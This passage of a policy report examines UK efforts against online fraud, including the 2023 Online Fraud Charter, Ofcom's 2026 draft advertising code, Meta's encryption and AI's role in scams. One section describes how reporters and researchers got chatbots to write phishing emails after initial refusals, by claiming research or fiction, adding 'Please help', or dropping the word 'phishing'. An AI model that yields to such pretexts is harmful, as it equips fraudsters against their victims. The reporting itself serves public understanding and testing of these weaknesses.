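At the same time, the UK also began requiring payment firms to reimburse victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000, a rule that took effect in October 2024, as Seers noted for Reuters. More people may report scams if they can get a refund, and the cost of refunds gives banks a reason to stop more scams.

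The main measures of fraud are moving in different directions. The Crime Survey's latest 11% rise came from bank and credit account fraud, but UK Finance recorded 17% fewer cases of unauthorised fraud (payments the customer did not approve) in the first half of 2026. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 220,000 cases on the National Fraud Database for the same six months, a record for the first half of a year. The survey asks people about their experiences, UK Finance counts affected cards and accounts, and the database holds cases that organisations have filed. A change in any one of these measures is weak evidence about AI.

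### AI as a defence

Tugendhat also told the RUSI audience that AI could help prevent fraud and that software was already stopping millions of scam texts. He closed by asking how to build AI models that resist criminal use, how to use AI to find and remove harmful content quickly, and how governments should balance progress and growth with safety and security.

AI companies have not stopped criminals from using their models. In the Reuters tests, chatbots often refused to write scam emails but then agreed when the reporter claimed to be doing research or writing a novel. GPT-5 complied when the reporter added "Please help". Heiding and colleagues had found that asking for an "email" instead of a "phishing email" was usually enough. Better training might stop the crudest requests, but a good phishing email can differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intention. Criminals can also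 run a freely available model on a private computer, where no company monitors its use, as Czybik and colleagues did in their research.

The evidence on detection is more encouraging, though mixed. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to judge 363 phishing emails, and it identified about 97% of them without wrongly flagging any legitimate ones. But they tested only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to show how often such a filter would block real messages. The German university's existing commercial filter caught only one of 3,949 emails in testing.

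Czybik and colleagues thought their software's reuse of sender names could have exposed the campaign, even though the text did not. Claude, too, often cited the sender's address as its reason for suspicion. An email provider or social media company that sees thousands of related messages can spot such patterns much more easily than a person looking at one.

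## Should technology companies be asked or compelled to act?

Tugendhat thought technology companies were often better placed than the government to identify fraudsters. In October 2022, five weeks into the job, he told a House of Lords inquiry that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, knew who had paid for an Instagram advert. He said it also knew the location of the person offering him strange financial deals under his own posts.

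He preferred to persuade companies to use that knowledge. In the Fraud Act 2006 and Digital Fraud Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2022), he said one telecoms company was behind its rivals in blocking scam texts, but he would not name it. He wanted to "encourage them into good behaviour without the need for embarrassment".

Yet he was open to compulsion. When the committee asked about a new offence of failing to prevent fraud, he said a "dissuasive power" over companies would be very useful, and that laws such as the Bribery Act had changed behaviour without many prosecutions. Parliament created the offence in 2023, and it took effect in September 2025, according to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026). But it applies to fraud by people acting for a company, such as employees and agents, so it does not make a social media company liable when a stranger buys a scam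 advert.

### What the companies promised

Twelve online services signed the Online Fraud Charter on 30 November 2023: Amazon, eBay, Facebook, Google, Instagram, LinkedIn, Match Group, Microsoft, Snap, TikTok, X and YouTube. The trade body techUK and the government signed too. The twelve services belong to only nine corporate groups. WhatsApp, which Meta owns along with Facebook and Instagram, was not on the list.

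The *Online Fraud Charter 2023* gave the firms six months to adopt nine groups of measures. These covered blocking fraud, letting users report it, taking it down, checking adverts, helping the police, sharing intelligence, publishing information about risks, warning the public and anticipating new threats.

Firms that sold advertising committed to verifying new advertisers and to confirming that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had authorised financial companies before showing their adverts. They also committed to checking whether the links in an advert changed while it was running, since a fraudster can get an advert approved with a harmless link and then send people somewhere else. Users would be able to report a fraudulent post within two clicks. Marketplaces would verify sellers, and dating services would let users verify their identity and choose to deal only with other verified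 users.

Other commitments were much looser. For adverts, firms only had to "commit to and/or move towards" two-click reporting. They were to remove fraudulent content immediately, but only once they had decided it broke their own rules. They could meet the transparency commitment by publishing help pages, and they had no target for reducing fraud. The Joint Fraud Taskforce was to hold them to account but could not penalise them.

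The check on financial advertisers was not new either. According to FX News Group's *UK MPs call for legislation against online fraudulent adverts*, techUK had announced in December 2021 that Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft would introduce it, and Google, TikTok and Amazon had already taken similar steps. That promise had no timetable, so the charter's six-month deadline was at least an improvement.

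The charter never mentions AI, although Tugendhat had given his RUSI speech on AI and fraud only a month earlier. Its closest reference is a pledge to study the risks of "future technologies". The omission makes little difference to some of the measures. A check on who is buying an advert works equally well whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and a fraudster who can produce a thousand adverts in an hour still needs accounts to place them. User reporting is more vulnerable to AI, because people have to recognise a scam before they can report it.

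### Would reputation be enough?

Tugendhat's main argument for a voluntary agreement was speed. The Online Safety Act had become law in October 2023, but Ofcom still had to write the codes to put it into practice. In a statement to Parliament, Tugendhat (2023) said that the signatories were willing to work "faster and in a more targeted fashion than regulation will require". techUK's deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, said the charter would make companies' existing work more consistent and better coordinated. He also noted that online fraud constantly changes, which is a reason to prefer commitments that companies can adapt without waiting for a new law.

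At the Home Affairs Committee in March 2024, Alison Thewliss, a Scottish National Party MP, asked Tugendhat whether all technology and social media companies were taking enough responsibility. He answered, "No, they are not." She pointed out that even the signatories could walk away without consequences. Tugendhat agreed, but thought that doing so would now damage their reputations much more because they had accepted responsibility. Thewliss doubted that they cared. She said that the bank TSB had found a third of adverts on Facebook Marketplace to be fraudulent, and that Meta had refused to accept the finding.

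Bad publicity works best when the public can compare companies, but the charter did not require them to publish how much fraud appeared on their services. A company that fails to meet its commitments is also unlikely to leave the charter, because remaining a signatory and doing little is easier and attracts less attention.

Tugendhat gave Google as his best example of what a company could achieve. He said it had stopped advertisers from promoting investments on its UK service unless the FCA regulated them. He thought these adverts had accounted for about 20% of online fraud, but told the committee he would have to check that figure. After the change, he said, "it went to zero".

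The claim about zero also looks wrong. *Google introduces new checks to tackle scam financial ads from today* (White, 2021) reported that Google began enforcing the rule in September 2021 but at first left out adverts for cryptocurrency and debt services. Search Engine Land's *Google financial services verification policies now rolled out in the UK* described only a decline in reports of scam adverts. Damian Collins, then the technology minister, had told the Lords inquiry much the same while sitting beside Tugendhat. He added that fraud seemed to have risen "quite dramatically" on Meta's services, especially Instagram. Facebook, he said, had no equivalent policy, although Meta had promised one ten months earlier.

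If fraudsters moved from Google to Instagram, the rule helped Google more than it helped the public. That is a reason to apply the same rule to every large platform at once, which is easier to do by law. Google's decision was also not entirely voluntary, because the FCA had warned that it could take legal action, according to Financial Reporter's *New Google rules require financial advertisers to be FCA regulated*.

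Tugendhat also told MPs that the 13% fall in fraud was partly the result of cooperation with companies. The charter cannot have caused the fall, because the government was already citing the figure when it announced the signing in *World first agreement to tackle online fraud*. Much of the period the Crime Survey covered also came before the Fraud Strategy of May 2023. Tugendhat himself offered another possible explanation, that fraud had risen during the pandemic when people moved their shopping and other business online. Some of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

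### Meta and encryption

Tugendhat's sharpest demand on a single company concerned child abuse, not AI. In May 2023 he attacked Meta's plan to introduce end-to-end encryption on Messenger and Instagram, which would prevent the company from reading users' messages. He cited the case of David Wilson, who had posed as a teenage girl on Facebook and blackmailed children into abusing others. Police were able to use evidence from more than 250,000 Facebook messages. Tugendhat said that without new safety measures, 20 million suspected cases of abuse a year would go unreported.

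Tugendhat said privacy mattered and that companies could protect it while keeping the technical means to find abuse, but he did not explain how. Privacy and security specialists reply that doing both is hard because if a company can inspect messages, hackers or a hostile government may find a way to use the same access. The company could instead scan messages on the user's phone before encrypting them, but a government could later order it to search for other things. Encryption also protects people, including children, from criminals who want to steal their messages and photographs.

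His figure of 20 million assumes that almost all of Meta's reports would stop. Meta could still check public posts, act on users' complaints and look for suspicious behaviour, such as an adult contacting large numbers of children. But these methods would not replace all the lost reports, because a child who is being groomed often does not realise it and so does not complain.

Tugendhat promised a campaign in newspapers, on air and online to tell parents about "Meta's choices". This put much more pressure on Meta's reputation than the fraud charter did, but it failed. In December 2023, days after signing the charter, Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default for personal messages on Messenger. The company may have thought that privacy would help its reputation more than the campaign would harm it.

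The same difficulty applies to fraud, because a company cannot read encrypted scam messages, but the charter left out encryption.

### The case for legal duties and financial liability

Consumer groups, banks and some parliamentarians argued that technology companies would do too little until fraud cost them money. UK payment firms must now refund most victims of authorised fraud, but technology companies have no such liability. According to Westminster Brief, a peer told the House of Lords in December 2025 that figures from the payments regulator suggested over 70% of scams by volume began online, 54% of them on Meta's services. The fraud minister, Lord Hanson, accepted that banks were "effectively subsidising" fraud (Parallel Parliament (2025)).

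The banks' history supports compulsion. They had a voluntary refund code from 2019, but Tugendhat told the Lords inquiry that refund rates were still inconsistent. In the first year of the compulsory scheme, victims got back 88% of the money it covered, or £173 million. However, refunds do not necessarily prevent fraud, and losses from authorised fraud rose in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026.

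If platforms had to pay part of each refund, they would have a stronger reason to turn away suspicious advertisers, even if they lost some revenue. *The new origin of APP fraud* (2026), by the industry body The Payments Association, argued for this kind of shared responsibility, although the association's members would benefit by paying less. Dividing the cost would be difficult because a victim might see an advert on Facebook, continue the conversation on Telegram and pay from a bank account, and each company would see only part of the fraud. Tugendhat also warned in 2022 that some people claiming refunds would be participants in the fraud posing as victims.

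The best-known evidence against the charter is a survey that the consumer group Which? published on the charter's first anniversary. The polling company Yonder questioned 2,068 adults online in November 2024, and 253 said they had lost money to an online scam in the past year. Which?'s *A Year On from the Online Fraud Charter* estimates from this that 6.6 million people had lost money, with a range of 5.9 million to 7.4 million. About three quarters of the victims surveyed (187) had lost money on platforms that had signed the charter. Which? concluded that the charter was "failing to deliver meaningful protection".

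The survey shows that scams were still common on these platforms but not whether the charter reduced them, because Which? had no comparable figure for the year before. The signatories include most of the country's largest online services, so most online scams would probably involve them even if the charter were working well. The firms also had until the end of May 2024 to adopt the measures, so about half of the losses could have come before the deadline.

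The total of 6.6 million may also overstate the amount of crime. The Crime Survey estimated that there were 4.1 million frauds of every kind in 2024. It covers only England and Wales, but nearly nine-tenths of the UK's population live there. One likely reason for the gap is that Which? counted goods that were "not as described", which can include an ordinary dispute with a seller.

### What the law now requires

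The Online Safety Act's first fraud duties took effect in March 2025. Platforms must now work to prevent fraudulent posts by users and remove those that appear. At the March 2024 hearing, Thewliss had said that nothing could be done about unpaid posts. The Act already covered them, but Tugendhat did not correct her and defended the supposed gap on grounds of free speech. Companies faced legal duties on users' posts before they faced them on adverts.

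The duties on paid adverts have taken much longer. Hanson (2025) told another peer in a letter that Ofcom would consult on them by early 2026, but the consultation began only on 10 July 2026, when Ofcom (2026) published a draft code of nearly 40 measures for the largest social media and search services. On 1 December the government backed the proposals, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026). Ofcom expects to announce its decisions by mid-2027, and Parliament must then approve the code.

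| Subject | Online Fraud Charter, 2023 | Ofcom's draft code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New advertisers | Verify them | Check that they work for the business they claim to represent |
| Financial adverts | Confirm that the FCA has authorised the company | Check that the advertiser may legally promote the product |
| Repeat offenders | Stop users removed for fraud from opening new accounts | Ban advertisers that post scams and stop them from returning |
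| Reporting adverts | Move towards two-click reporting for users | Give police and other expert bodies a dedicated channel |
| AI | Study the risks of "future technologies" | Test AI tools for making adverts and fix weaknesses |
| Consequences of failure | Criticism from the Joint Fraud Taskforce | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

Several of the measures are stricter versions of what the companies had promised to do by May 2024. Ofcom said in its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) that no major platform had all the measures in place. This suggests that after three years of voluntary action, much still needed to be required by law. It does not prove that any firm broke the charter, which was narrower and let each firm decide which measures applied to it.

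Even the new code will leave gaps. Ofcom estimates that scam adverts cost UK victims over £200 million a year, but says that fraudsters most often reach people online through direct messages. The Act also largely excludes the automated auctions that place adverts across other websites. The Home Office has begun another voluntary partnership with the advertising industry to address these adverts, and it is due to report in early 2027. The Home Office has said it will legislate before the next election if the partnership does not bring enough improvement.

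The government had promised two reviews of the charter. The first was due after six months, during the 2024 general election campaign. The second must wait until the Online Safety Act is fully in force. In the 2026 strategy, the Home Office said the charter had strengthened the platforms' processes and that data sharing had since increased. It called broader progress "uneven" and said some services still had significant weaknesses, but it did not name them or mention the result of the first review.

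Officials were also still planning to develop measures of how much fraud each part of the online industry carried. Tugendhat's department had intended to publish these figures in 2023, and his argument about reputation depended on them. The government has been stricter with telecoms companies. Their second charter, signed in November 2025, came with a promise to report to Parliament on their progress every six months until the end of 2027.

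Critics thought the new strategy asked too little of platforms. The law firm CMS's *Stop! What should organisations Think of the new UK Fraud Strategy?* noted the lack of specific proposals for new duties on social media companies. Martin Lewis, the consumer campaigner whose face often appears in scam adverts, had welcomed the charter in 2023 and promised to watch whether companies kept their word. By May 2026 he and the head of Which? were complaining to the Prime Minister of a "lack of action". In their letter, published by White (2026) in *Martin Lewis*, they argued that companies had the technology to stop fraud but lacked the incentive.

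### What he asked of AI developers

Tugendhat asked much less of the companies that built AI. At the International Security Expo in September 2023, he called for work with private companies on AI safety measures, and at RUSI he asked how developers could make their models resistant to criminal use. Neither led to an agreement like the charter. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all develop AI models, but they signed the charter as platform operators and promised nothing about fraudsters' use of their models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did not sign.

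It was practical to start with the platforms because criminals can get round the limits of any one chatbot but still need to reach victims through an advert, a profile or a message. AI policy also belonged to another department. But AI developers can sometimes see a user preparing a fraud before they contact any victim, and Tugendhat did not ask developers to look for such users or report them.

Ofcom's draft code would go a little further by requiring platforms that offer advertisers AI tools to test whether criminals could use those tools to make scams. The requirement would not cover adverts written with a separate chatbot, although the platform would still have to check who was placing them.
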